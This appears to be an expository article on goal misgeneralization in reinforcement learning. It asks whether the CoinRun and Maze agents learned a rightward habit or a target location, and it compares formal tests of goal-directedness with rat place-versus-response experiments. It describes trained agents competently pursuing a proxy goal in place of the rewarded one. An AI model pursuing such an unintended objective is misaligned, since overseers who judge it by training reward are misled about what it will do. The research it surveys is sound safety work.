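# Directional action biases and navigational targets in reinforcement learning misgeneralization

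## The two agents and the question they raise

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The standard examples come from two simple video games. In 2021, researchers who had met through the AI Safety Camp trained one agent to reach a coin and another to reach a piece of cheese. When they moved the coin and the cheese, both agents went competently to the wrong place. Each agent may have learned to find its way to a particular place, or it may only have learned to move in one direction, which happened to lead there. The researchers themselves have classified the failure in two different ways.

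### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation, which in these games is a small image of the screen, and chooses an action. Now and then the environment also returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the learned rule that turns each observation into probabilities over its actions. Training adjusts the policy over many millions of steps to make the actions that led to reward more probable.

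What training tries to raise is the expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode (one play of the game), with later rewards counting for slightly less. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ with reward function $R$ it is

$$V^R(\pi;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the game at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With the value of 0.999 that the 2021 group used, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 90% of its worth. Note that $R$ depends on the action as well as on the states before and after it. A reward function can pay for arriving somewhere, and it can equally pay for pressing "right".

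The training distribution is the range of levels sampled in training and how often each kind appears. A proxy is a feature that correlates with reward across that distribution but later stops doing so.

Each network has two outputs, an actor and a critic, on top of a shared image-processing trunk. The actor, or policy, picks the moves. The critic estimates future reward, and training uses these estimates to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Because the critic does not pick moves, its estimates can conflict with the actor's choices.

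### CoinRun and the maze

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left and must get past fixed and moving obstacles, which kill on contact, to reach a single coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. The episode ends when the agent takes the coin, when it dies, or after 1,000 steps, and a good player finishes in 50 to 500 steps. In the levels used in the 2021 experiments, a wall stands just beyond the coin.

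CoinRun later became part of Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. To stop agents from memorizing levels, an algorithm generates a practically endless supply of them for every game. When Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on levels in a fixed order and then shuffled the order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the games in general. An agent trained on a very large number of different levels has to have real skill at jumping chasms and dodging saws, and it keeps that skill when the coin moves.

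The second game, Maze, puts a mouse in a maze with one piece of cheese. Each episode uses a new maze, from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left and can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. The mazes contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and gives a reward of 10.

In Maze, the image shows the whole maze at every step, including the cheese and the corners, so a destination is visible from the start. In CoinRun, the image is centred on the character and moves with it, so the right-hand wall comes into view only when the agent gets near it. Neither network has memory, so each move depends only on the current image. In the middle of a long level, a CoinRun agent therefore can't see its supposed destination and has no record of where it has been. Going right is about all a sensible policy could do there,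 whatever it had learned.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their agents on 100,000 levels of each game for 200 million steps. Each run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so these are very small systems by 2026 standards. After training, they put the coin at random places in the level, and the agent mostly ran past it to the right-hand end. They altered the maze game so that the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When they then put the cheese at random places in the maze, the mouse went to the top-right corner instead of to the cheese.

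Koch and colleagues called this an objective robustness failure. They later adopted the name goal misgeneralization from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), whose *Goal Misgeneralization* also repeated the CoinRun experiment. As Koch and colleagues define it, an agent trained on a reward $R$ fails in this way if it scores badly in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function $R'$, which they call its behavioural objective. An agent has a behavioural objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps predict what it does, a test borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". The network need not represent the objective anywhere. The definition excludes agents that act at random and the trivial objective that rewards an agent for whatever its policy already does.

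This definition leaves open what kind of thing the agents learned. A reward function can reward an action, so "keep moving right" counts as a behavioural objective just as "get to the right-hand end" does. In the slides for a 2022 conference talk, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues also required the policy to be goal-directed, in addition to being capable. Under that wording, it is doubtful that a habit of moving right would count as goal misgeneralization.

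### Direction or destination

A directional bias is a tendency to choose certain actions, such as "right", wherever the agent is. A navigational target is a place or object that the agent heads for from many starting points, even when the route first leads away from it. A behaviour can be explained by a directional bias (the bias reading) or by a navigational target (the goal reading). For CoinRun, the bias reading is that the agent moves right and jumps over obstacles. The goal reading is that it is heading for the end of the level and would turn back if it overshot.

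In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of every level. A policy that always presses right and clears the obstacles will therefore collect it, as will a policy that heads for the end wall or one that heads for the coin. The training reward depends only on reaching the coin, so it doesn't show which of these rules the policy followed.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) made the underlying point exact in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Take a true goal $R$ and a proxy goal $\tilde{R}$. A level $\theta$ is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the true goal:

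$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Pursuing the proxy perfectly earns full reward on such a level, so training there never discourages it. Their running example is again a mouse that should go to the cheese but may learn to go to the corner, though in their mazes it is the top-left corner.

The definition compares a proxy with the true goal, but the same reasoning applies to two rival proxies. Suppose one policy follows a direction and another seeks a place, and both choose the same actions in every state that comes up in training. Their expected returns are then equal on every training level, so more training on the same levels will not favour either. Which policy the agent learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and the learning algorithm, meaning the kinds of rule that training most readily produces among those that fit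 equally well.

Reward rules out habits too crude to solve the training levels. This makes little difference in CoinRun, where moving right with well-timed jumps is close to a full solution. It matters more in the maze, because the route to the top-right corner of a large maze nearly always includes some steps left or down. A mouse that only moved up and right would get stuck in a dead end and receive no reward. So explaining the maze agent's behavior as a directional bias requires a subtler bias than the CoinRun habit, one that at least responds to nearby walls.

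### How the discoverers changed their classification

The group announced its results on the forum LessWrong in June 2021, in the post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr (Jack Koch) and Langosco (2021). The post classifies both CoinRun and the maze with the cheese in the corner, which the group called Maze I, under "action space proxies", where the agent has replaced the reward with something stated in terms of its own moves, such as "move right". The 2021 paper has the same classification in almost the same words, except that according to the post the reward "could not have been identified" from a simple visual feature, while in the paper it "could have been". The paper's version must be the intended one, since the coin and the cheese are both plainly visible yellow objects.

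Further down, both texts describe destinations. The CoinRun agent has learned to "reach the far right end of the level", and the maze agent navigates to a corner. jbkjr and Langosco hypothesize that training favors the policy of going to the end of the level because it is simple, since in terms of actions it amounts to moving as far right as possible. They say the same is true of the maze.

A commenter, adamShimi, doubted that last step because navigating to the top-right corner "feels significantly more complex than always move right". The objection seems correct. No single action or fixed pair of actions takes a mouse to the corner of a random maze, so whatever the maze agent learned must be more complex than "move right". Another commenter, Jacob Hilton, a co-author of Procgen, was sure that the CoinRun agent was pursuing the end of the level and not the coin. That was the natural comparison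 to make in 2021, but it leaves out a third possibility, that the agent had simply learned to move right.

Koch and colleagues later revised the paper and gave it the same title as the talk; the latest version dates from January 2023. This version drops the single class of action space proxies. It lists Maze I under location proxies and CoinRun under both directional and location proxies, because the CoinRun actor's behavior fits a directional proxy while the critic's values fit a location proxy. In a new experiment, the group made the end wall of CoinRun passable. The actor kept going right, through the wall, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of it.

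The directional label is the relevant one for the agent's behavior, because only the actor chooses moves. This work provides weaker support for the maze agent's new label. The comparison of actor and critic used only CoinRun, so it isn't evidence that the maze proxy is a location.

Descriptions of the CoinRun objective remain inconsistent. The revised paper presents it both as moving right and as reaching the right-hand end. Shah and colleagues, reporting their replication, describe the misgeneralized goal as "reaching the end of the level". That wording implies a navigational target, but moving the coin is not enough to establish that the agent has one.

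### The fixed-corner agent and the 5×5 agent

The literature contains more than one maze agent. The Maze I agent, here called the "fixed-corner agent", trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner. The same group also trained 15 networks, numbered $n = 1$ to $15$. Network $n$ trained with the cheese on a random free square within the top-right $n \times n$ squares of the maze, so $n = 1$ is the fixed-corner condition.

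In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) chose the network with $n = 5$, the 5×5 agent, for close study. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns). Most later analysis of maze agents concerns this agent rather than the one in the original experiment.

This seemingly slight change to the training levels affects what an agent could learn from the reward. For the fixed-corner agent, every training maze was non-distinguishing, meaning that going to the corner and going to the cheese were the same thing, so the network could earn full reward without detecting the cheese. The 5×5 agent had to detect the cheese to earn full reward consistently, because a mouse that ran to the extreme corner and stayed there would often have missed it by a few squares. Training therefore rewarded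 finding the cheese, at least at short range and in that part of the maze. In the smallest mazes, the 5×5 region covers the whole maze, so the cheese could be anywhere.

When the cheese is moved, the fixed-corner agent still heads for the corner, whereas the 5×5 agent goes to the cheese in some mazes, towards the top right in others, and occasionally to neither. Evidence that the 5×5 network keeps track of the cheese is therefore not evidence that the fixed-corner network does. Mini and colleagues found their behavioural results mostly consistent across more than a dozen of the networks, which suggests that the 5×5 agent is not an outlier. But readers can easily confuse the two agents, because Mini and colleagues sometimes write that the cheese was "in the top right corner" during training when they mean the 5×5 region.

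## What a directional bias and a target each predict

A directional bias and a target predict different behavior only on certain levels. The phrase "a tendency to go right" is too vague to identify those levels, because it covers both a policy that always presses right and one that heads right but steers around walls. These policies fail on different levels, so each needs its own definition.

### Three rival policies

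A *blind directional bias* gives every action a fixed probability and ignores the image. The probability of action $a$ is the same in every state $s$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = p_a$$

A mouse with a blind bias towards the top right mostly presses "up" and "right", even when a wall is in the way and stops it from moving.

An *obstacle-aware bias* also senses adjacent walls. The state affects its choice only through $O(s)$, the set of moves open from the current square:

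$$\pi(a \mid s) = f(a, O(s))$$

An agent whose directional bias depends on which moves are open usually takes a favoured move if one is open, and takes another open move if none is. It must also treat any two squares with the same openings alike, wherever they are in the maze. The CoinRun agent's habit is closer to this kind of bias than to one that ignores its surroundings, because the agent times its jumps to the obstacles on the screen.

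A *target-seeking policy* prefers moves that reduce $d(s,g)$, the number of steps along the passages from $s$ to a target $g$, so the correct move may be left or down. Like a behavioural objective, such a policy is defined by behaviour alone, so a large enough table of correct moves would qualify.

### Six changes to a level

| Change | Blind bias | Obstacle-aware bias | Target-seeking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
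| Reward moved | Keeps to its direction | Keeps to its direction | Goes to its usual place |
| Start moved past the target | Moves further away | Moves further away | Turns back |
| End point removed | Carries on | Carries on | Stops, returns or searches |
| Forced detour (the only route includes moves against the favoured direction) | Gets stuck at a wall | Often gets through, with some wandering | Follows the route |
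| Usual route blocked, another open | Gets stuck at the block | Takes the open move nearest its direction, wherever that leads | Takes the other route |
| Effects of the controls swapped | Presses the same buttons and goes the wrong way | Presses the same buttons and goes the wrong way | Corrects itself, if it can detect the swap |

The original test of moving the reward cannot distinguish between the three rival explanations, because under all of them the agent ignores the coin or the cheese.

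The most direct way to distinguish a target from either bias is to start the agent past the target, because only an agent with a target would turn back. An experimenter would have to build new levels for this, since there is no space beyond a corner, and in CoinRun a wall stands just after the coin. The end of the CoinRun level would also have to be on the screen at the start, because a network without memory could not otherwise tell that the end was behind it.

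Removing the end point is harder to interpret, because the prediction depends on what the target was. If the target was a particular wall or the spot in front of it, the agent should stop there or come back. If it was "the furthest point to the right, wherever that is", then opening the wall moves the target further away, and the agent should carry on exactly as a biased agent would. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall of CoinRun passable and used the result to decide between "move right" and "move to the wall". The result does distinguish between those two, but it doesn't rule out every possible target.

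A forced detour separates the blind bias from the other two policies, but whether it also separates an obstacle-aware bias from a target depends on the layout. Blocking the usual route can separate all three if the opening nearest the favoured direction doesn't lead to the target. The blind bias then pushes against the block, the obstacle-aware bias takes that opening, and the target-seeking policy takes the route that reaches the target, even if it starts by going backwards. Ordinary Procgen mazes don't allow this test because they have no loops, so a block anywhere on the path cuts the corner off completely. The experimenter has to remove a wall elsewhere first, which produces a kind of maze that the agent never met in training.

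Swapping the controls, so that pressing "right" moves the mouse left, can distinguish a directional bias from a target only if the agent has memory or keeps learning during the test. Such an agent can discover the swap. If it has a target, it should find the button that now takes it there, while an agent with a bias toward pressing "right" will go on pressing it. The memoryless CoinRun and Maze networks can't discover the swap. The image of any given square is unchanged, so they will press the same buttons there with the same probabilities as before. A memoryless agent with a target would press "right", move left, and press "right" again, so its failure to reach a target wouldn't be evidence about whether it had one.

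Passing these tests is stronger evidence than failing them. If an agent turns back after starting past the end, or goes the long way round a block, its behavior is hard to explain by a directional bias. An agent that fails may have such a bias, or the changed level may have looked so unfamiliar that the agent could not use the skills it had.

### A worked maze

A small maze shows how much evidence a detour provides. Its squares are labeled (column, row), from (1,1) at the bottom left to (3,3) at the top right. The lines are passages, and everything else is wall.

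```
(1,3)   (2,3)---(3,3)
  |       |
(1,2)   (2,2)---(3,2)
  |               |
(1,1)---(2,1)---(3,1)
```

The only route from (1,1) to (3,3) is right, right, up, left, up, right. The left-hand column is a dead end. Suppose a mouse takes this route without a wrong step. That run supports one policy over another to the extent that the run is more probable under the first policy.

The blind bias presses "up" and "right" with probability 0.45 each, and "left" and "down" with probability 0.05 each. The target-seeking policy makes the correct move with probability 0.9 at every square. The obstacle-aware bias splits a probability of 0.9 equally among the open moves that go up or right, and 0.1 equally among the other open moves. If one of these groups is empty, the other gets all the probability.

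| Square | Open moves | Correct move | Blind bias | Obstacle-aware bias | Target-seeking policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | right, up | right | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (2,1) | right, left | right | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (3,1) | up, left | up | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (3,2) | left, down | left | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (2,2) | up, right | up | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (2,3) | right, down | right | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
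| Whole route | | | 0.00092 | 0.091 | 0.53 |

The blind bias produces the route with probability $0.45^5 \times 0.05 = 0.00092$, or about once in 1,100 attempts. The target-seeking policy produces it with probability $0.9^6 = 0.53$, which is 576 times as high, so one run that follows the route is enough to reject the blind bias.

The route does not rule out the obstacle-aware bias, which would produce it with probability 0.091, so the ratio in favour of the target falls to 5.8. Someone who initially thought these two policies equally likely would then be about 85% confident in the target. Clean runs through three such mazes would raise the ratio to about 198, since the ratios for independent runs multiply.

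A single detour refutes a blind bias but is only weak evidence against an obstacle-aware one. At (3,2) the obstacle-aware mouse can only go left or back down, so it goes left half the time, and the forced step left favours the target by a factor of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. The choices at (1,1) and (2,2), where both open moves are favoured ones, contribute the same factor. The two policies agree on the remaining squares.

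A better test maze would include a dead end in the direction the bias favours. For example, a square could be open upwards, to the left and downwards, where the way up is a dead end and the way left leads to the corner. The obstacle-aware bias goes left there with probability 0.05, and the target-seeking policy does so with probability 0.9. Going left at this one junction is therefore 18 times as likely under the target-seeking policy, which is about three times the ratio from the whole 3×3 maze.

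Reaching the corner is weak evidence of a target, because an obstacle-aware mouse with only a directional bias always gets to (3,3) eventually if it keeps moving. It needs about 37 moves on average, more than half of them in the dead end, though the shortest path takes six. An experimenter who records only whether the mouse arrived, and not its path, could easily mistake a directional bias for a target.

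All these figures depend on the assumed probabilities. If the target-seeking policy moves correctly 80% of the time instead of 90%, the ratio of 5.8 drops to 2.9. Memory would matter even more, because an obstacle-aware mouse that remembered its last square and turned back only when it had to would take the route half the time, almost as often as the target-seeking policy. The agents-and-devices calculation of Langosco and colleagues extends this kind of comparison by averaging over many possible targets and habits.

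### Place and response learning in rats

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1940s. A rat that reliably finds food in a maze might have learned where the food is or just to turn right at the junction. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) recounts how this question divided two schools. Clark Hull thought that animals learn by strengthening links between stimuli and responses. Edward Tolman thought that they learn how the places around them are related and use that knowledge to reach a goal.

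Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. II*, tested the two accounts in a plus-shaped maze. Rats started from the north arm on some trials and the south arm on others, with food in the east or west arm. For the place group, the food stayed in one arm, so a rat had to turn right from one start and left from the other. For the response group, the food changed arms along with the start, so the same turn always led to it. Whyte (2009), in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning*, reports that every rat in the place group reached the criterion of ten trials in a row without an error, but only three of the eight rats in the response group did so within 72 trials. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that rats can learn either rule but that orienting towards the goal is the "simpler and more primitive" disposition.

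Their experiment measured which rule rats learn more easily when only one rule is rewarded, whereas either rule would have earned the CoinRun and maze agents full reward. A closer parallel is a maze with a single start and a single food arm, in which the experimenter occasionally starts the rat from the opposite side. The rat ends up in the empty arm if it repeats its usual turn, and reaches the place where the food used to be if it makes the opposite turn.

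*Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine* (Packard and McGaugh, 1996) used this design. Rats had four training trials a day for 14 days, always from the same start box, with one test from the opposite box on Day 8 and another on Day 16. Three minutes before each test, the experimenters injected either salt water or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences nearby brain tissue. The salt-water rats went to the food's usual place on Day 8 but made their usual turn on Day 16. They had switched rules, although both rules had worked equally well throughout training.

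When lidocaine silenced the hippocampus, the rats had no preference on Day 8 and repeated the turn on Day 16. When it silenced the caudate nucleus, they went to the place on both days. So the rats still knew the place on Day 16, and this earlier rule guided them again when the caudate nucleus was silenced. A behavioural test shows which rule is in control at the time, but it can't rule out that the animal has learned others. The same caution applies to a network with several interacting parts.

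The shift from place to response has appeared in some later experiments but not in others. Whyte describes an experiment by Chang and Gold in which five of six rats went to the place on the first test, after 20 training trials, but most repeated the turn on the later tests. *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum* describes a similar experiment that tested 12 rats on Days 8 and 16. Place and response choices were equally common on both days, although eight of the rats switched strategies between them.

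According to Goodman, rats tend to go to the same place when the room around the maze has many visible landmarks, and to repeat the same turn when it has few. By 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle had concluded that rats are by nature neither place learners nor response learners, and that further experiments to prove them one or the other would be fruitless.

A more serious difficulty arises in applying these results to game agents. A rat's right turn is relative to its own body, whereas "right" in CoinRun or Maze is a fixed direction on the screen. The equivalent of "move right" is therefore a rule such as "run west at the junction". A rat following this rule would count as a place learner in both classic experiments, because the food arm lay to the same side of the room from either start in Tolman's maze and in the test Packard and McGaugh used. The experiments therefore distinguish a place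 from a turn of the body but not from a compass direction, which is the distinction needed to compare the bias reading with the goal reading.

Whyte explains that Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews raised this objection in 1949 and removed the overlap by moving the whole maze around the room. When the maze shifted sideways, a fixed place in the room could lie east of the junction on one trial and west of it on the next. Rats that had to find a fixed place made the most errors, while rats that could rely on a constant direction made the fewest.

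Skinner and colleagues found a similar result in 2003. Most of their place rats never managed 18 correct trials out of 20. But when they rotated the maze between trials instead of shifting it, the place rats learned as quickly as the others. They thought the rats hadn't noticed the shift because the views from the two positions were so alike. Whyte found the same contrast between shifting and rotating in a maze filled with water. So a rat that is able to learn places can still fail a test of place learning because it can't tell where it is starting from.

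Hamilton, Akers and colleagues separated place from direction in *Evidence for a shift from place navigation to directional responding*, and tracked the balance between them over training. Their rats swam from four different release points to a platform hidden just under the surface of a round pool. For the test, the experimenters removed the platform and moved the pool 75 cm. A rat that had learned the platform's place in the room would then search the opposite part of the pool from a rat that had learned a direction.

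| Training trials before the test | Rats that preferred the place | Rats that preferred the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 1 |
| 24 | 4 | 4 |
| 36 | 0 | 8 |

The groups were small, and the preference for the place after 12 trials was weak, and most measures fell short of statistical significance. This preference also depended on an unusually full pool, with only 4 cm of opaque wall showing above the water. In pools with a prominent wall, the same laboratory had found that rats favoured the direction after as few as 8 trials and as many as 240.

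The rats shifted from a place rule to a direction rule while their performance stayed level. By the third block of four trials they were reaching the platform in under seven seconds on average, and their times did not improve significantly after that. A network's rule could also keep changing after its reward curve flattens, so a test halfway through training might give a different answer from a test at the end.

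Tolman's group also ran the best-known version of the blocked-route test, which Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish reported in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*. Duvelle and Grieves (2026) review it and its successors in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*. The rats first learned a winding path to food. The experimenters then blocked this path and offered 18 new ones fanning out from a central platform. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took the path that led closest to the food's old position, and nine took the next most popular one. The original analysis left out the six leftmost paths, so about one rat in twelve would have taken any given path by chance. Tolman interpreted the result as evidence that the rats had inferred a shortcut.

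A simpler possible explanation is that the rats took the shortcut by running towards the light, since the only lamp in the room stood behind the food. The rats had also explored the blocked path first, and then most of the alternatives, before the experimenters recorded a choice. Scoring the first move instead would have given quite different results.

Later experiments seldom reproduced the shortcut. Duvelle and Grieves counted 47 experiments in 13 published studies, including the original, and found shortcutting above chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32%, the animals favoured paths next to the one they had trained on. An obstacle-aware bias predicts the same choice, because an agent with that bias takes the nearest opening when its usual way is closed.

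## Formal criteria for calling a policy goal-directed

In the 3×3 maze, the comparison was between one target and one habit. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, extended it to families of goals and habits. They call a system a device if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an agent if the reward it maximizes describes it best. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A system that only reacts to its inputs can still be an agent. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is such a system, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. So the CoinRun and Maze networks' lack of memory doesn't determine whether they are agents or devices.

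### The two mixtures

Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this test. It compares two probabilities for a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what a policy observed and did in an episode:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R) \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

The priors $\eta_{\rm agt}$ and $\eta_{\rm dev}$ are the weights an observer gives to each reward function $R$ and each device $d$ before seeing any behaviour. Each sum is therefore a weighted average, or mixture, over all reward functions or all devices.

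For a device, $p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)$ is how often $d$ would produce the trajectory $\tau$. For an agent, the observer also needs a model of how reliably the agent pursues its reward. Langosco and colleagues mention the maximum-entropy model, $p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R) \propto \exp(R(\tau))$, where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory. Under this model, trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and one more unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable.

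A policy then undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the changed environment and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ holds on average for its trajectories there. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of each goal $R$ is proportional to $p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$, so the goal with the largest product fits best.

### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20×20 gridworld, using scripted movements instead of trained networks. The misgeneralizing script took the shortest path from a random start to a fixed square, although the real goal was elsewhere. The robust script took the shortest path to the real goal wherever it was. A third script imitated a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. It moved randomly for up to 50 steps and followed the old route if it reached it.

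The calculation used a simpler model in place of the maximum-entropy one. In this model, an agent makes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and errs otherwise, averaged over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. Each possible goal was a single square, and all goals had equal weight. The devices observed only the kind of square next to them in the direction of their last move.

| Scripted policy | $-\log p_{\rm agt}$ | $-\log p_{\rm dev}$ | Probability of an agent |
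|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralizing | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Stuck when its start moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number means a better explanation. The misgeneralizing script's gap of 15.9 means its movements were about eight million times as probable under the agent mixture.

The check shows that the test detects a target when the experimenters have built one in. It does not show whether the fixed-corner maze agent has a target, because the script was designed to head for a fixed square. The check also included no script with a directional bias. The devices could not have represented the obstacle-aware bias, because they observed only one neighbouring square. If a real mouse had such a bias, the test might classify it as an agent because no device in the mixture behaved like it.

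Langosco and colleagues did not run the calculation on CoinRun or the Procgen mazes. They concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the sums quickly become intractable in large, complex environments.

### "Move right" under the test

Orseau and colleagues tested simple behaviours in their own gridworld, with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. Their method classified a mouse as a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps or turned whenever a wall was in front of it. It classified a mouse that ran directly to a balloon as an agent, by a factor of about 940, and did the same even for one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. These results don't settle how to classify a mouse that runs right and ends up somewhere that could have been its goal.

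A corridor makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose it has 21 squares, and a mouse at the left-hand end presses "right" 20 times and arrives at the other end. Every square is a possible goal with weight 1/21. Only the end square makes all 20 moves correct, and averaging over the error rate gives it a likelihood of

$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{20}\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{21}$$

The agent mixture is therefore about $1/441 = 0.0023$, since the other goals add only 2%.

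For the devices, every move happens in the same situation, in which the square ahead is empty and the previous move was right. Orseau and colleagues give equal prior weight to every set of probabilities for the four moves in that situation, so the device mixture is $3!\,20!/23! = 0.00056$. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 0.80. Langosco and colleagues describe a different prior in their appendix. It divides the weight equally among devices that each have one preferred move per situation and occasionally err. A quarter of those devices prefer "right" here, so the mixture is $\tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{21} = 0.012$, and the probability that the mouse is an agent falls to 0.16.

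So the same run counts as an agent under one reasonable prior and as a device under another. More evidence of the same kind, such as a run in a longer corridor, strengthens both conclusions and widens the disagreement.

The result also depends on which goals are on the list. If the list includes a reward for rightward progress, pressing "right" is the best move wherever the way is open. In the corridor, an agent with that reward would behave exactly like a device that always presses "right", given the same error rate. Runs along the corridor therefore leave the odds between the two at whatever the observer assumed at the start.

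### Every policy is optimal for some reward

This is a special case of a general problem. For any policy that always makes the same move in the same state, there is a reward function that pays for exactly those moves:

$$R_\pi(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy earns the maximum reward at every step, however pointless its behaviour looks. A policy that moves at random is also optimal if the reward is always zero. Being optimal for some reward is therefore not evidence that a policy has a goal.

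*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) describes two ways around this. An observer can leave the agent's own actions out of the reward, basing it only on something like position, or can penalize complicated rewards. Both methods stop an arbitrary table of moves from counting as goal-directed, but they do little to exclude "move right", because a reward for pressing "right" is very simple and a reward for rightward progress depends only on position.

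MacDermott and colleagues then measure how much better a utility function $\mathcal{U}$ predicts a policy's moves than chance does:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, and $\pi'$ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for $\mathcal{U}$, which are the most random policies at each attainable level of utility. In the paper's example, a mouse chooses once between left and right. It scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if it always does. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure treats consistent avoidance like consistent pursuit.

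In the corridor, with four actions and 20 moves, the constant "right" policy scores $20 \log 4 = 27.7$, the highest possible score. It gets this score whether the utility function rewards pressing "right", making rightward progress, or only finishing on the end square. The policy therefore counts as fully goal-directed under this measure, but the score doesn't show whether it has a target.

The measure can, however, identify a goal narrower than the official reward. In a small gridworld with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the rewarded area from one square along each edge to four. The optimal policy's score for the official reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest rewarded squares, and a utility function for those squares alone predicted its behavior better than the official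 reward did.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a similar measure, which gives a similar result for "move right". The measure is the probability of drawing a policy when optimizing a random reward, divided by the probability of drawing it at random from all policies. For example, a corridor might have ten squares, two possible moves and a reward on one random square. The constant "right" policy is the best one if the reward is on the right-hand end square, which has probability 1/10. The chance of drawing that policy from all $2^{10}$ policies is 1/1,024, so the ratio is about 102, which favours goal-directedness.

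All these scores depend on which levels the observer runs the policy in. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the CoinRun work to show why it matters. They suggest that intervening on the environment might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the policy's behavior in the usual levels.

### Would the policy have been different?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses such interventions to define an agent as a system that would have adopted a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse on ice, with cheese that is usually on the right. The mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If the ice came to reverse most moves, a mouse that could learn this from repeated trials would start choosing left.

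Kenton and colleagues contrast the mouse with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any plan could, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They object that the test of Orseau and colleagues uses only a system's actual behavior, so it could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

The constant "right" policy isn't an agent by this definition, since it presses "right" whatever the button does. A trained network that finds its way to a corner from anywhere in the maze generally wouldn't be an agent either, because its weights no longer change. Kenton and colleagues accept this result and classify the training process as the agent, while saying that the learned policy in general is not one.

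Retraining does not distinguish a bias from a target. If an experimenter swapped the controls and trained a new CoinRun agent, it would presumably learn to press "left" to move right, whether it had acquired a habit or a search for the end wall. The change would show only that training responds to reward. To count as goal-directed, the policy itself would have to be able to adapt, as in the swapped-controls test.

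### Results from 2025 and 2026

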